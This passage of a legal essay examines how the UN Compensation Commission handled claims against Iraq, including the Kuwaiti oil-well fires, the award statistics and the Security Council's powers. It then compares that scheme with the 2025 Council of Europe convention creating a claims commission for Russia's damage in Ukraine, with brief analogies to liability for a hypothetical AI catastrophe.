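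Gaffey links the UNCC's lack of an elaborate adversarial procedure to the Security Council having established Iraq's liability and Iraq having accepted it. That is a good reason not to hear Iraq again on whether the invasion was lawful, but a weaker reason to limit what Iraq could say about who damaged an oil well, which nobody had yet decided. De Silva describes due process for Iraq in the early years as "extremely limited". It improved later, and for the environmental claims the UNCC gave Iraq $14 million in technical assistance, paid from Iraq's own oil revenue.

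The panel found that Iraqi forces had directly caused most of the fires by detonating explosives on the wellheads, and that the evidence Iraq cited was consistent with this. It accepted that allied bombing might have caused part of the damage, but did not estimate how much. It said an estimate would make no difference, because Iraq was liable under paragraph 21 of Decision 7 for losses from military operations by either side.

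*International Decisions* (1998), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, summarises the outcome as holding Iraq liable even for the bombing damage because that damage was directly linked to Iraqi conduct. The panel's reasoning was slightly narrower. It found a direct link between Iraqi explosives and most of the fires, and relied on the rule for any damage the coalition might have caused.

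Without the rule, Iraq's argument might have reduced the award. The panel would have had to determine which of the 798 wells the coalition had hit, five years after the event and long after repair crews had cleared the wreckage. At some wells it might have found both explosives and bomb damage. It would then have had to divide shared costs, such as camps and communications, between the fires Iraq had to pay for and those it did not.

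The UNCC faced losses with several causes, and when those losses came from the fighting, it held one party responsible for all of them. The usual contrast between Kuwait, with a single obvious cause, and an AI catastrophe, with many contributors, is therefore too simple. This weakens the second premise of the prediction about AI, since having many contributors does not by itself prevent a mass-claims body from paying people.

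But the rule worked under favourable conditions. The UNCC never treated the coalition as a wrongdoer, so the case offers little guidance on the general rules that apply when several parties are at fault. It was also obvious who should pay, because Iraq had started the war and the coalition had come to end the occupation. If two AI developers and a careless grid operator all contributed to a month-long blackout, the parties would dispute which of them should pay. Even after wars, not every commission has followed the UNCC. The one that later heard the claims of Eritrea and Ethiopia took a narrower view of what a state must pay for when it attacks unlawfully.

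The panel recommended an award of $610,048,547, about 64 per cent of the company's slightly reduced final claim. The Governing Council took the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the Well Blowout Control Claim* (1996) on 17 December. The panel moved most of the rest of the claim, $337.6 million, to the company's other claims, mainly because equipment bought for the fires was later used to rebuild the oil fields. It rejected only about $3.1 million, mostly pay for the company's own firefighters, whom the company would apparently have had to pay even without the invasion.

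### What the totals show

The UNCC had considered about 2.69 million claims by the time it finished processing them in 2005. Claimants had sought $352.5 billion in total. These figures come from the Governing Council's final declaration on Iraq's payments, which Bettauer (2022) reproduces with a commentary in *Governing Council Decision 277 (U.N. Compensation Comm'n)*. The UNCC awarded $52.4 billion to 1,543,619 claimants, so roughly 57 per cent of the claims succeeded and the awards came to about 15 per cent of the total sought.

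The table shows the results by type of claim. The numbers of claims filed are approximate and come from Kazazi, and the other figures come from Gaffey.

| Type of claim | Filed | Successful | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from Iraq or Kuwait | over 923,000 | 852,499 | $3.1 billion |
| Death or serious injury | about 6,000 | 3,935 | $13 million |
| Individual losses up to $100,000 | over 1.7 million | 672,519 | $5.2 billion |
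| Individual losses above $100,000 | about 12,000 | 10,673 | $3.5 billion |
| Companies | about 7,000 | 3,703 | $26.4 billion |
| Governments and international organisations | about 400 | 290 | $14.1 billion |

Two facts suggest that the UNCC had to do more than quantify losses. Well over a million claims failed completely, whereas nearly every claimant should have received something if the Security Council had left only the amounts to be decided. And more than half of the successful claims were for departure, where the payment was fixed and there was no individual loss to price.

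These figures do not show that causation was the main obstacle, since a claim could also fail because the claimant could not prove the loss or had already claimed for it. About nine in ten failures were among individual claims of up to $100,000, a group that Kazazi notes included around 1.2 million salary claims by Egyptian workers in Iraq. Even if every other claim in the group had failed, the Egyptian claims would still account for about half a million failures. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on one unusual set of claims. By contrast, about 92 per cent of people who claimed for leaving Iraq or Kuwait succeeded.

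The 15 per cent figure is harder still to interpret because it compares the awards with what claimants asked for, and some of them probably asked for too much. Gaffey presents it as a sign of how thorough the review was, and it may be, but the totals do not show why the UNCC did not award a particular dollar. The claim might have been for an indirect loss, for a loss that nobody could prove or for a shop worth less than its owner thought, or another panel might have dealt with the loss under a different claim, as with the oil company's equipment.

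We also learn very little from them about people like the nurse and the shopkeeper. Fewer than 4,000 companies, governments and international organisations received more than three quarters of the money. One award of $14.7 billion, for oil Kuwait could not produce or sell because of the damage to its fields, made up 28 per cent of the total.

The environmental claims show more clearly how difficult the remaining questions could be. Gaffey reports that twelve governments filed 168 of them, for about $85 billion. The UNCC accepted 109, or 65 per cent, but awarded only $5.3 billion, or 6 per cent of the amount claimed. One difficulty was establishing a sufficient causal link when the environment had not been pristine before the war and there were few earlier measurements for comparison. A government could show that part of its coast was full of oil in 1991, but tankers had been using the Gulf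 for decades, and some of the pollution might have been there already. The "either side" rule could not help because the competing cause was ordinary pre-war pollution, not the coalition, so the commissioners had to separate war damage from earlier pollution as best they could.

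## Whether the Security Council may rule on a state's liability

The UNCC could bind Iraq only if the Security Council had the power to create it, and lawyers have disagreed about whether it did since the early 1990s. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different acts as one. The first is stating that a government must compensate the victims of an attack. The second is deciding, either in the Council itself or through a body it creates, that the government owes a particular shopkeeper $200,000. The third is making the government pay her, for instance by taking a share of its oil revenue.

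In Iraq's case, the Council stated the liability in paragraph 16 of Resolution 687, created the UNCC to decide the claims, and raised the money through a levy on Iraqi oil exports, backed by the embargo. The UN Charter does not expressly give the Council power over compensation at any of these stages, but a lawyer can accept that it has the power at one stage and reject it at the others. Only the statement of liability is a finding of responsibility made before the claims, so it matters most to anyone who hopes for a similar finding after another catastrophe.

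### Graefrath's case against the UNCC

Graefrath complained in 1995 that most writers took the legitimacy of the compensation scheme for granted. His argument starts from the claim that the Council's powers have limits. Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. In Article 25, members agree to carry out its decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", so on his argument a decision that goes beyond the Charter is not binding.

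Few lawyers would deny that the Council's powers have limits. Christian Tomuschat, a German member of the International Law Commission who read those powers broadly, told his colleagues that even the loose phrase "international peace and security" had limits. But no court automatically reviews the Council's resolutions. The International Court of Justice can consider a resolution if it comes up in a case or a request for advice, and it never ruled on the UNCC.

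Graefrath next argues that Chapter VII gives the Council only a policing function. Under Chapter VI, the Council helps states settle their disputes and can recommend terms, but it cannot impose them. Under Chapter VII, it can give orders. Graefrath thinks it may do so only to stop the fighting or remove a specific danger, so that the states involved can then settle their dispute peacefully. If the Council could impose a settlement just by invoking Chapter VII, he argues, the difference between the two chapters would disappear. He accepts that the Council has wide discretion in deciding what threatens the peace and that it may use measures the Charter does not list, but he thinks those measures must directly help restore peace.

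He then applies this test to each stage of the scheme against Iraq. The Council may confirm that a duty to compensate exists, because the duty follows from the wrongful act and the Council only records a consequence of its own finding that a state has broken the peace.

The Security Council has no power to decide individual claims. It was for Iraq and the injured states to settle how much Iraq owed, to whom and on what evidence, either by negotiation or in a court that both sides had accepted. The Council also could not give this work to the UNCC, because a subsidiary organ cannot have powers that its parent lacks.

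Graefrath argues that the Security Council is also not entitled to enforce payment, because collecting a debt from a defeated state does not restore peace. By April 1991 the fighting was over, and Iraq had left Kuwait and accepted liability in principle. He objects to using the embargo to collect payment, and to an October 1992 resolution that ordered states to hand over frozen Iraqi oil money, 30 per cent of it for the compensation fund. China abstained on that resolution and called it an extraordinary measure. Graefrath compares the threat of renewed force to the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, which followed a finding that Germany had failed to pay its reparations.

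On this argument, paragraph 16 is valid, but the UNCC's awards did not bind Iraq or any other state. Denmark, for example, could have ignored the UNCC and negotiated a lump sum with Iraq to cover the Danish dairy and all other Danish claimants.

Graefrath also considers whether the scheme could have had another legal basis. The UN could not claim compensation for itself, since the coalition, not the UN, had fought the war. Kuwait and its allies could have set up a reparation commission, as the victors did after both world wars, but he denies that they could pass the job to the Council. The Allies had given the Council a task of this general kind after the Second World War, when they asked it to guarantee the status of Trieste. The Council accepted only after deciding that the task fell within its responsibility for peace, so the request did not enlarge its powers.

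The argument depends heavily on the narrow reading of Chapter VII. If making an aggressor pay can count as restoring peace, the objection to enforcement largely fails and the objection to deciding claims becomes much weaker. Support for the narrow reading comes mainly from the Charter's structure and from other lawyers who read it the same way.

### Compensation before Iraq

Graefrath finds further support in the Council's practice. His main examples are these six resolutions, all adopted after armed attacks.

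| Resolution | Attack | The Council's words on compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 262 (1968) | Israel's raid on Beirut airport | It considered Lebanon entitled to appropriate redress |
| 290 (1970) | Portugal's invasion of Guinea | It demanded full compensation, and asked the Secretary-General to help Guinea assess the damage |
| 387 (1976) | South Africa's aggression against Angola | It called on South Africa to meet Angola's "just claims" for full compensation, and to restore the equipment its forces had seized |
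| 455 (1979) | Southern Rhodesia's attacks on Zambia | It called for "full and adequate compensation" from "the responsible authorities" |
| 487 (1981) | Israel's attack on Iraq | It considered Iraq entitled to appropriate redress |
| 527 (1982) | South Africa's attack on Lesotho | It demanded that South Africa pay full and adequate compensation |

The wording ranges in strength from "consider", which is close to giving an opinion that somebody is entitled to redress, to "demand", which is close to ordering payment. The phrase in Resolution 455 leaves some doubt about who had to pay, because no state recognised the regime in Southern Rhodesia and Britain was still the territory's lawful ruler. None of the six fixed a sum or created a body to decide claims.

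These texts support the view that the Council may state a duty to compensate, but they are weaker evidence that it may do so with binding force. Vera Gowlland-Debbas, in a 1994 article that Graefrath quotes, observed that the Council had never linked its earlier calls for compensation to decisions under Chapter VII. The Council first did so in 1991. Graefrath writes that the Council's competence to confirm the duty "does not raise any question". That seems a little too confident, since the earlier practice mostly shows the Council urging governments to pay.

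The resolutions also differ in how the Council knew who was responsible. In 1981 it noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for the destruction. Portugal denied having invaded Guinea. The Council sent a mission there to investigate, then demanded compensation about two weeks after the attack. So the Council has found a government responsible despite its denial, although the question of whose soldiers had landed was fairly simple.

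Britain and France objected to the whole practice in the 1976 debate on Angola. The British representative accepted that there might be extensive damage and good grounds for claims, but said the Council was "not a court of law" and legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. The French representative added that the Council was not qualified to judge whether claims for damages were well founded.

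Pakistan's representative replied that the Council had not set an amount or a method of payment, which would indeed be work for a court. The representative said the Council, as a political body, had noted that South African forces had entered Angola and occupied part of it for a time, and "that fact alone called for compensation".

Graefrath thinks Pakistan was right, and that Britain and France had confused stating a duty with deciding claims. This is a fair description of Resolution 387. But Pakistan's answer depended on a fact the Council could simply note. If South Africa had plausibly denied the troops were its own, somebody would have had to weigh the evidence, and the British objection would have been much harder to dismiss.

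Fifteen years later, Britain and France sponsored Resolution 687, and this time Yemen and Cuba accused the Council of taking on a court's work. The British representative replied that the Council should neither forget the need for compensation nor cripple Iraq's economy, but he did not address the objection about the Council's powers. Compared across the two debates, governments' views on the question may have depended on which state would have to pay.

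### The stricter view

Some lawyers deny even the power that Graefrath allows. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, wrote in 1993 that the Charter did not seem to cover "the assessment of responsibility", except that the Council could determine that an act of aggression had taken place and which state had committed it. His colleague Mohamed Bennouna went further, telling the commission that the Council was a political body which did not apply the law, and that it exceeded its powers whenever it decided on a state's legal responsibility.

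Iraq is an awkward case for the exception about aggression. The invasion was a clear act of aggression, but in August 1990 the Council avoided that label and determined only a breach of the peace. If Arangio-Ruiz is taken literally, it could be said that the Council never made the one finding that would have entitled it to assess Iraq's responsibility. This objection is rather formal, since only the word "aggression" was missing. The exception matters more for disasters without an invasion. If a government merely failed to supervise a company whose AI system caused a catastrophe, its failure would not be aggression in any ordinary sense, and on this view the Council could not rule on its responsibility.

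One objection to the stricter view is that the Council often has to make legal judgements to do its job. The best-known example is its declaration that South Africa's continued presence in Namibia was illegal. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that member states had to act on that declaration, although Graefrath notes that the court's broad account of the Council's binding powers did not win general support. The Council also makes such judgements in less prominent matters. Kirgis (1995), in *The Security Council's First Fifty Years*, mentions a 1994 statement that the detention and mistreatment of UN observers in Liberia flagrantly violated international humanitarian law, and calls such pronouncements quasi-judicial.

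The Council's judgement is also less final than a court's, since paragraph 16 bound the UNCC but no other tribunal. Bennouna's objection would be stronger if the Council claimed to settle a state's responsibility for all purposes and in every court. A political organ's finding seems easier to defend when it serves only as a premise for its own claims body, provided the law and the facts are as clear as they were in Kuwait.

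Arangio-Ruiz considered whether the Council's practice after the Cold War might have widened its powers. He thought that conclusion "problematic" because it would require showing that the practice had changed the law. There has been little practice since, and de Silva points out that nobody has replicated the UNCC, even though principles of state liability arguably applied in other international conflicts after 1991. Still, opinion does not seem to have moved towards the sceptics. When Open Society Foundations reviewed the UN's options for Yemen in 2022, it did not dispute the Council's power to create a reparations programme, but it thought the General Assembly would need the consent of the states concerned.

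### Could making Iraq pay restore peace?

The opposite view is that Chapter VII covers far more than stopping a war. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, wrote that the aim of restoring peace appeared to leave the Council "room for almost any action" reasonably related to continued peace and security in the Gulf (quoted in Graefrath). He was interpreting Resolution 687, not offering a full defence of the UNCC. Schachter's *United Nations Law in the Gulf Conflict* (1991) was also guarded about the war as a whole, which he thought could plausibly be seen either as a vindication of international law or as another example of the dominance of power and national self-interest.

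Tomuschat argued in 1994 that if the Council was the main body responsible for world peace, it should be able to decree the essential elements of a durable peace. But he had also told the International Law Commission that the Council's functions were essentially those of the police, and that it could under no circumstances act as a court. His position may therefore be closer to Graefrath's, and less supportive of the UNCC, than his 1994 argument suggests. He could have thought that compensation was part of a durable peace and still wanted a body other than the Council to decide each claim.

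One can reasonably argue that compensation did help to restore peace. An invader that pays nothing has less to deter it from invading again, and its neighbours are left with a grievance. Caron (2015) counts claims from more than eighty countries. Without a common scheme, Iraq might have had to negotiate with each of them separately, and it would probably have paid the strongest governments first. Elyse Garmise, who criticised the scheme's resemblance to Versailles, still saw some justification for it in the UN's central role in the war and the slowness of the International Court of Justice.

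Graefrath answers that convenience does not create a legal power, and that reparations can also endanger peace. Those imposed on Germany after the First World War fed nationalist propaganda and failed even as a way of collecting money. The history does not clearly favour either side, because the effect of reparations depends on the amount, the method and the politics of the country that has to pay. This is a problem for Graefrath's argument. He accepts that the Council normally judges which measures peace requires, so he has to explain why it may not make that judgement about compensation.

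His reason is that almost anything can be connected to peace. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice had already warned in his dissent in the Namibia case that one could too easily present any acute international controversy as a latent threat to peace. If any reasonable connection is enough, the Council could impose a border, a trade agreement or a change of government whenever it had nine votes and no veto.

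A less drastic way to limit the Council is to ask whether a measure is proportionate. Kirgis distinguishes legitimate enforcement from retribution, and suggests that sanctions imposed during an actual threat are probably not disproportionate if the Council tries to match them to the seriousness of the situation and lets food and medicine through. By that test, a levy on oil income is easier to defend than an embargo that keeps a country poor until it pays. The embargo on Iraq was also tied to disarmament, so it was not purely debt collection. Graefrath's objection applies more strongly to the levy and the seizure of frozen funds, because compensation was a much larger part of their purpose.

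### Could the Council create a body to decide claims?

The UNCC's early defenders wrote more about its design than about the Council's powers. Crook (1993), in *The United Nations Compensation Commission*, described an innovative mechanism that the Council had built in little more than a year and that might have to handle millions of claims. Crook was working at the US mission in Geneva, so he was not a detached observer. According to Graefrath, he traced the UNCC's jurisdiction to the two resolutions in which the Council had stated Iraq's liability. That does not answer the objection, because a body can state that a country is liable without having jurisdiction to decide who should be paid.

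In 1992 David Caron, an American scholar of international claims, called the UNCC an innovative alternative to a purely judicial model. Carlos Alzamora, the Peruvian diplomat who ran its secretariat, defended it as a way to bring swift justice to millions of victims. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither establishes that the UNCC was lawful.

A more relevant defence is that the UNCC was not a court, so the Council did not need judicial powers. The Secretary-General took this line in his report of May 1991. Graefrath replies that checking claims and valuing losses is what courts do when someone sues for damages. The hearing on the Kuwaiti oil wells supports his view, but it is hard to call the fixed payment of $2,500 to a nurse who fled Kuwait a judgment. *The UN Compensation Commission: Lessons of Legitimacy, State Responsibility, and War Reparations* (2004) calls the UNCC a hybrid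 of an administrative claims procedure and an international tribunal, which is probably the best description.

Even if the UNCC did judicial work, the Council may still have had the power to create it. In 1993 and 1994 the Council set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, although it could not have tried anybody itself. Kirgis writes that such tribunals might be based on the doctrine that the UN has implied powers to carry out its functions, or on Article 41, which lets the Council choose measures short of armed force. In October 1995, in the case of Duško Tadić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals chamber upheld the tribunal's creation under Article 41. It held that the Council had created a court as a means of restoring peace, rather than delegating a judicial function of its own.

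This is the most serious problem for the claim that a subsidiary organ can do only what its parent could do. If the rule were that simple, neither tribunal could exist. Graefrath might well have accepted that result. He complained that the Secretary-General's report on the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on Resolution 687 as a precedent, and using each new body to justify the next is somewhat circular.

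The comparison also shows a weakness in the UNCC. The Security Council did not control the judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal, whereas the UNCC's final decisions came from a Governing Council of fifteen governments, which could raise or lower the amounts its commissioners recommended. *Humanitarian Considerations in the Work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* stresses that the commissioners served in a personal capacity and were chosen for their integrity and expertise. Hazel Fox, a British international lawyer, objected in 1992 that they had no security of tenure and that the Governing Council appointed them for specific tasks. These accounts are compatible, since commissioners can reach their recommendations independently even if the governments receiving them are free to ignore them.

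Fox took a middle position. She thought the Council could perhaps create the commission and the fund under Chapter VII, but that a separate body or procedure should determine the claims. This seems more persuasive than either extreme. The tribunals suggest that the Council can create a body to do work the Council could not do itself, but the argument is much stronger when that body is independent of the Council.

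### Did Iraq's acceptance make up for a lack of power?

If Iraq had validly agreed to the UNCC, the argument about Chapter VII might not matter, at least between Iraq and the claimants. States often create claims bodies by agreement. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981, needed no Chapter VII powers because both governments had accepted it. The Belgian lawyer Pierre d'Argent suggested in 1992 that the Council had prudently demanded Iraq's acceptance so that nobody could later dispute its powers.

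Iraq could consent to pay Kuwait, but it could not give the Council authority over other states, and the Council had ordered those states to hand over frozen oil money. An agreement between Iraq and the claimants could make Iraq's promise binding, but it could not make every act of the Council lawful. Nor could it change the Charter, as Graefrath's example of Trieste suggests.

It is also uncertain how much Iraq agreed to. The commission it accepted on 6 April 1991 had no rules yet. Even Schachter, whom critics cite for his broad view of the Council's powers, described the notice of 6 April as an acceptance of liability "in principle". This lends some support to Graefrath's claim that Iraq had conceded the duty but not the procedure, although the Council's president had called the acceptance unqualified.

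The rules then gave Iraq less of a say than it had reason to expect. In May 1991 the Secretary-General proposed that Iraq be told of all claims and have the right to comment on them to the commissioners. The Council approved the part of his report that set up the commission, but told the Governing Council merely to take the part on procedure into account. Under the rules of June 1992, Iraq could comment on periodic summaries, within 30 days for the simplest groups of claims and 90 days for the rest. In 1993 it complained that the summaries did not even give the claimants' names. Fox argued that if the scheme was based on consent, Iraq was entitled to put its view on the law and the facts. One can reasonably say that Iraq agreed to let a commission decide what it owed, but it is much harder to say that it agreed in advance to have almost no part in the process.

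Iraq accepted liability in March and April 1991 under the threat of force, while the authorisation to attack it was still in effect. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter. Iraq's acceptance was not an ordinary treaty, but a similar rule would presumably apply.

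Because of the words "in violation", the rule protects only the victims of unlawful threats. If any threat of force made consent void, most peace treaties would be void, including the 1947 treaties in which Italy and Hungary agreed to pay reparations. Graefrath cites those treaties as a better model because the parties agreed on a total, but the defeated countries had little more choice than Iraq did. The Council had authorised the coalition to use force, and if that authorisation was still valid in April, Iraq's consent was probably valid as well. Graefrath argues that the Council could not extend the authorisation after the fighting had ended, least of all to secure payment. If he is right, Iraq has a serious argument that its consent was void.

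Iraq's consent is therefore a poor substitute for the Council's powers, because the validity of that consent depends partly on those powers. Consent is most useful in supporting the statement of liability, but it is least needed there, since Iraq would have owed compensation for the invasion anyway. Iraq's promise does, at least in principle, make it difficult for Iraq to deny the debt. Consent is least useful in supporting the UNCC's procedure and the enforcement measures, to which Iraq objected.

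Iraq's later cooperation is weak evidence that it accepted the Security Council's right to impose the scheme. According to the UNCC's *Governing Council* page, Iraq regularly addressed that body's opening meetings, and it paid the awards over three decades. But it did so under resolutions that the Security Council considered binding, and under an embargo for much of that time. When the Security Council ended the UNCC's mandate on 22 February 2022, no one had asked the International Court of Justice whether the Council had the power to create it.

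## The Ukraine commission, where Russia's responsibility is assumed by treaty

The Security Council cannot use its powers against a permanent member that votes no. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the next day it vetoed a draft resolution condemning the invasion. The states that wanted Russia to pay compensation therefore had to make a finding of responsibility elsewhere. They started in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and then concluded a treaty among themselves.

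### From a recommendation to a treaty

On 27 February 2022 the Security Council called an emergency special session of the General Assembly. Russia could not veto this decision because it was procedural. On 2 March, with 141 states in favour, the Assembly deplored Russia's "aggression against Ukraine" as a violation of the Charter's ban on the use of force. The Security Council had avoided the label "aggression" for Iraq.

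The Assembly turned to compensation on 14 November 2022, in Resolution ES-11/5. It recognised that Russia must bear the legal consequences of all its internationally wrongful acts, including by making reparation, and that an international reparation mechanism was needed. It also recommended that states create a register of damage. The resolution passed with votes from 94 of the UN's 193 members, slightly under half, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. Many governments that had condemned the invasion evidently did not want to endorse reparations for it.

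The General Assembly can only recommend payment, so resolution ES-11/5 did not oblige Russia to pay anyone. The resolution also left willing states to create the new bodies in cooperation with Ukraine, which avoided the need for the consent that Open Society Foundations thought a programme run by the Assembly itself would require.

They did so through the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation that promotes human rights and the rule of law and is separate from the European Union. Russia had not been a member since March 2022. In May 2023 the Council of Europe set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which traces its origin to ES-11/5. The Register opened for claims on 2 April 2024. It collects claims and evidence but does not decide who should receive money.

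That task belongs to a planned International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which will also take over the Register. Its founding treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), which opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. The convention is open to states that voted for ES-11/5, members of the Council of Europe, and participants in the conference that adopted the convention.

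### Article 3(4) and paragraph 16

Article 3(4) of the Convention directs the commission to work "on the basis that" Russia is responsible under international law for the damage its wrongful acts have caused. In *Designed for Justice, Dependent on Politics* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Roos Fransen, a doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna, describes the drafting as a deliberate echo of Resolution 687. The two texts are similar, but almost every part is worded differently.

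| | Resolution 687, paragraph 16 | The Convention, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The Security Council "reaffirms" | The commission "shall work on the basis that" |
| The state's position | "liable under international law" | "responsible", also "under international law" |
| Losses | any "direct" loss, damage or injury | "all damage, loss, or injury" |
| The wrong | "unlawful invasion and occupation of Kuwait" | "internationally wrongful acts in or against Ukraine", which under paragraph 1 include "its aggression" |
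| Victims | "foreign Governments, nationals and corporations" | under paragraph 1, "all natural and legal persons concerned" and the State of Ukraine |

Paragraph 16 is a statement about Iraq, whereas Article 3(4) is an instruction to the commission about how to do its job. Read strictly, Article 3(4) only prevents the commission from asking whether Russia is responsible, and contains no finding that it is. An accountant can similarly value a company on the assumption that it will stay in business without promising that it will. The members express their own view in Article 21, where they "recognise" that Russia must bear the consequences of its wrongful acts.

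Assuming Russia's responsibility may have a legal purpose, because the commission then does not have to rule on it. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the International Court of Justice refused to decide a dispute among other states because it would first have had to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which had not consented to the case. The rule in that case is about courts and might not apply to the commission anyway, because the Convention describes the commission as an administrative body. Fransen thinks the design avoids some of the problems of establishing liability when the responsible state is absent.

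The change from "liable" to "responsible" probably matters little. Responsibility is broader, since it also covers duties such as stopping the wrongful conduct, but the commission can only award compensation.

Leaving out "direct" could matter more. Suppose a bakery in Lviv, far from the front, has lost a third of its sales because many of its customers have moved abroad. The UNCC could cite the word "direct" to refuse such a claim. Article 3 requires only that a wrongful act "caused" the loss. The commission could still refuse the baker, because the general law of reparation also excludes losses that are too remote, but it would have to decide for itself which losses those are. Its governing council of nine to fifteen member states will write the rules on evidence, valuation and compensation, and may well adopt something like the UNCC's list of direct losses.

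The most important difference between the texts is how they identify the wrong. The Security Council named an event and called it unlawful. Article 3(4) alone is nearly circular, because every state is responsible for damage caused by its internationally wrongful acts, and the commission would still have to decide which of Russia's acts were wrongful. The cross-reference to paragraph 1 mostly solves this by listing Russia's "aggression in violation of the Charter" among those acts. The commission could not accept Russia's February 2022 claim that it was acting in self-defence, because lawful self-defence does not violate the Charter.

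Paragraph 1 also lists violations of the laws of war and of human rights law. A former prisoner whom Russian guards tortured could therefore rely on the torture itself, without having to trace it back to the invasion. Fransen considers this an important innovation because victims of such violations could bring claims directly to an international body. UNCC claimants had to go through their governments, and Eritrea and Ethiopia presented all the claims to the commission that heard their dispute.

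Governments around the world claimed against Iraq under Resolution 687, but Ukraine is the only state that Article 3 of the Convention names as a possible victim. Poland, for example, would apparently have no claim for the cost of sheltering refugees.

### What a claimant would still have to prove

A woman whose flat in Kharkiv burned down after a missile strike in 2023 would not have to prove that the invasion was unlawful. She probably would not have to show that the missile crew broke the laws of war either, since the aggression is itself one of the wrongful acts Russia must answer for. Paragraph 16 gave the same advantage to the baker beside the Kuwaiti barracks.

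She would have to prove that the flat was hers, that it was in Ukraine, that the damage occurred on or after 24 February 2022, and what it was worth. She would also have to show that one of Russia's internationally wrongful acts caused the damage. According to the Register of Damage for Ukraine's *Claims and Process* page, this last requirement already applies when she files her claim. It should be easy to meet if a Russian missile caused the damage, but harder if the fire started when debris from a Ukrainian air-defence missile fell on her roof.

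For Kuwait, the UNCC's rule on military operations "by either side" would have settled the matter, but the Convention has no such rule. The commission might reason that nobody would have fired the interceptor without the invasion, though it would have to adopt that reasoning as a rule or argue it case by case. It would face a similar choice over a shop that local thieves emptied while the police were away. Article 3(3) empowers it to settle such "factual, legal, and policy issues". Panels of three commissioners will then examine whether the claims are substantiated.

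Fransen writes that the Convention provides for individualised review instead of mass adjudication. This may be too strong, since Article 18 allows for panels to group claims and directs the governing council to follow their grouping. If millions of people file claims, the commission will probably need fixed payments or sampling for at least some groups.

The starting date of 24 February 2022 excludes many people entirely. A man whose house in Donetsk burned down in the fighting of 2015, for example, cannot claim. Markiyan Klyuchkovsky, who runs the Register, gave the main reason in LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026), which is that the international community, including the General Assembly, recognised Russia's aggression in law as of that date. The scope of the compensation scheme thus follows that of the earlier political finding. The preamble makes clear that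 Russia is not absolved of responsibility for what it did from 2014, and members may extend the commission's mandate back to 20 February 2014, but the amendment would take effect only after every member had ratified it.

### Whom the assumption binds

Article 3(4) binds the commission. Article 3(6) requires the commission's members to treat its decisions as "finally resolving all factual and legal questions" about a claim, but only "so far as the operation of the Commission is concerned". A Polish court hearing a different case about the Kharkiv flat would therefore probably be free to reach its own conclusion.

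Russia is not bound by the treaty unless it joins. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Russia already owes reparation under general international law, whether or not it joins, but it remains free to reject the commission's account of the facts, its methods and its figures.

Article 75 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception for aggressor states, preserving obligations that a treaty may impose on them as a result of measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. The argument that ES-11/5 was such a measure seems weak, since the resolution only made recommendations and the Convention's drafters presumably had stronger measures in mind.

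As a UN member, Iraq had to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and it had accepted Resolution 687 in writing. Russia has no equivalent duty to carry out decisions made under the Convention, and it has not accepted the Convention.

A finding by a court with jurisdiction would be harder for Russia to dismiss. The European Court of Human Rights, a Council of Europe court, can still judge Russia for acts committed before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, told Ukrinform that the court continues to rule on Russia's violations during the war, and that Russia used to pay the court's awards while it was a member (*Ален Берсе, генеральний секретар Ради Європи*, 1 December 2026). Article 19 of the claims commission's own Convention requires its panels to take relevant international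 judgments into account. The commission could therefore rely partly on a court's reasoning about Russia's conduct, and not only on its members' assumption that Russia is responsible.

### The terms on which Russia could join

Russia may join the commission at any time after the Convention enters into force, but Article 28 requires it to make a declaration. In it, Russia must accept its responsibility for damage caused by its wrongful acts in or against Ukraine, expressly including the aggression. It must also agree to honour the commission's decisions, to provide the amount awarded "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine", and to reimburse other members for what they have spent running the commission.

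The declaration would turn the assumption in Article 3(4) into an admission. If Article 28 is read literally, that admission would be broader than the commission needs, because the article omits the starting date of February 2022. Other members can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but Russia's withdrawal would take ten years unless the Convention ended sooner.

The reference to another amount agreed with Ukraine leaves room for a peace settlement in which Russia pays a lump sum. Graefrath wanted Iraq and the injured states to negotiate in much this way. Such a settlement could benefit claimants, but the lump sum might cover only a fraction of the awards.

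Russia seems to have little reason to accept these terms soon. The Convention mainly offers it a seat in the assembly of members and the right to present its views to the governing council, with no ceasefire or relief from sanctions. Iraq, defeated and under embargo, at least got a formal ceasefire in return for accepting its terms.

While Russia stays outside the Convention, it has no specific right to comment on claims, although Article 20 requires "appropriate procedural safeguards" in all proceedings. The Convention also limits Ukraine's influence. If either state sits on the governing council, it must abstain on the choice of commissioners, the rules of evidence and valuation, and the claims themselves. The council can send a panel's recommendation back with reasons but, unlike the UNCC's Governing Council, cannot change the amount itself. In these respects the commission looks more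 independent than the UNCC.

### An award without a fund

Suppose the commission awards the woman from Kharkiv €80,000. Article 21 records an expectation that Russia will pay. The other members do not have to contribute, and she cannot enforce the award in their courts unless their national law expressly allows it. The Convention does not create a compensation fund, but Article 22 lets the assembly of members consider how to pay claimants "after funding has become available".

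At the same stage, a successful claimant against Iraq might have waited years for her money, but she knew it would come from Iraq's oil revenue. Western governments have frozen a large amount of Russian state money since 2022, but the Convention gives the commission no claim on it, and confiscating a foreign state's property raises separate legal problems.

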